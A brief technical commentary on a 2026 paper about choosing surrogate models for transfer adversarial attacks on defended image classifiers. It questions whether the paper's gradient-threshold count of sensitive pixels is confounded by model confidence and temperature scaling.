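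In July 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* proposed choosing a surrogate with a compact set of sensitive pixels. Its rationale is that defended targets often smooth away or ignore changes to other pixels, so spreading an attack over many pixels wastes part of the perturbation. The method counts a pixel as sensitive if the magnitude of its gradient exceeds 0.00001. If this is the gradient of the usual loss, the count also depends on confidence, because a very confident model has a small gradient everywhere. Temperature scaling would then change the count without changing the surrogate's weights, and repeating the count at several temperatures would show how much the ranking of surrogates depends on confidence.
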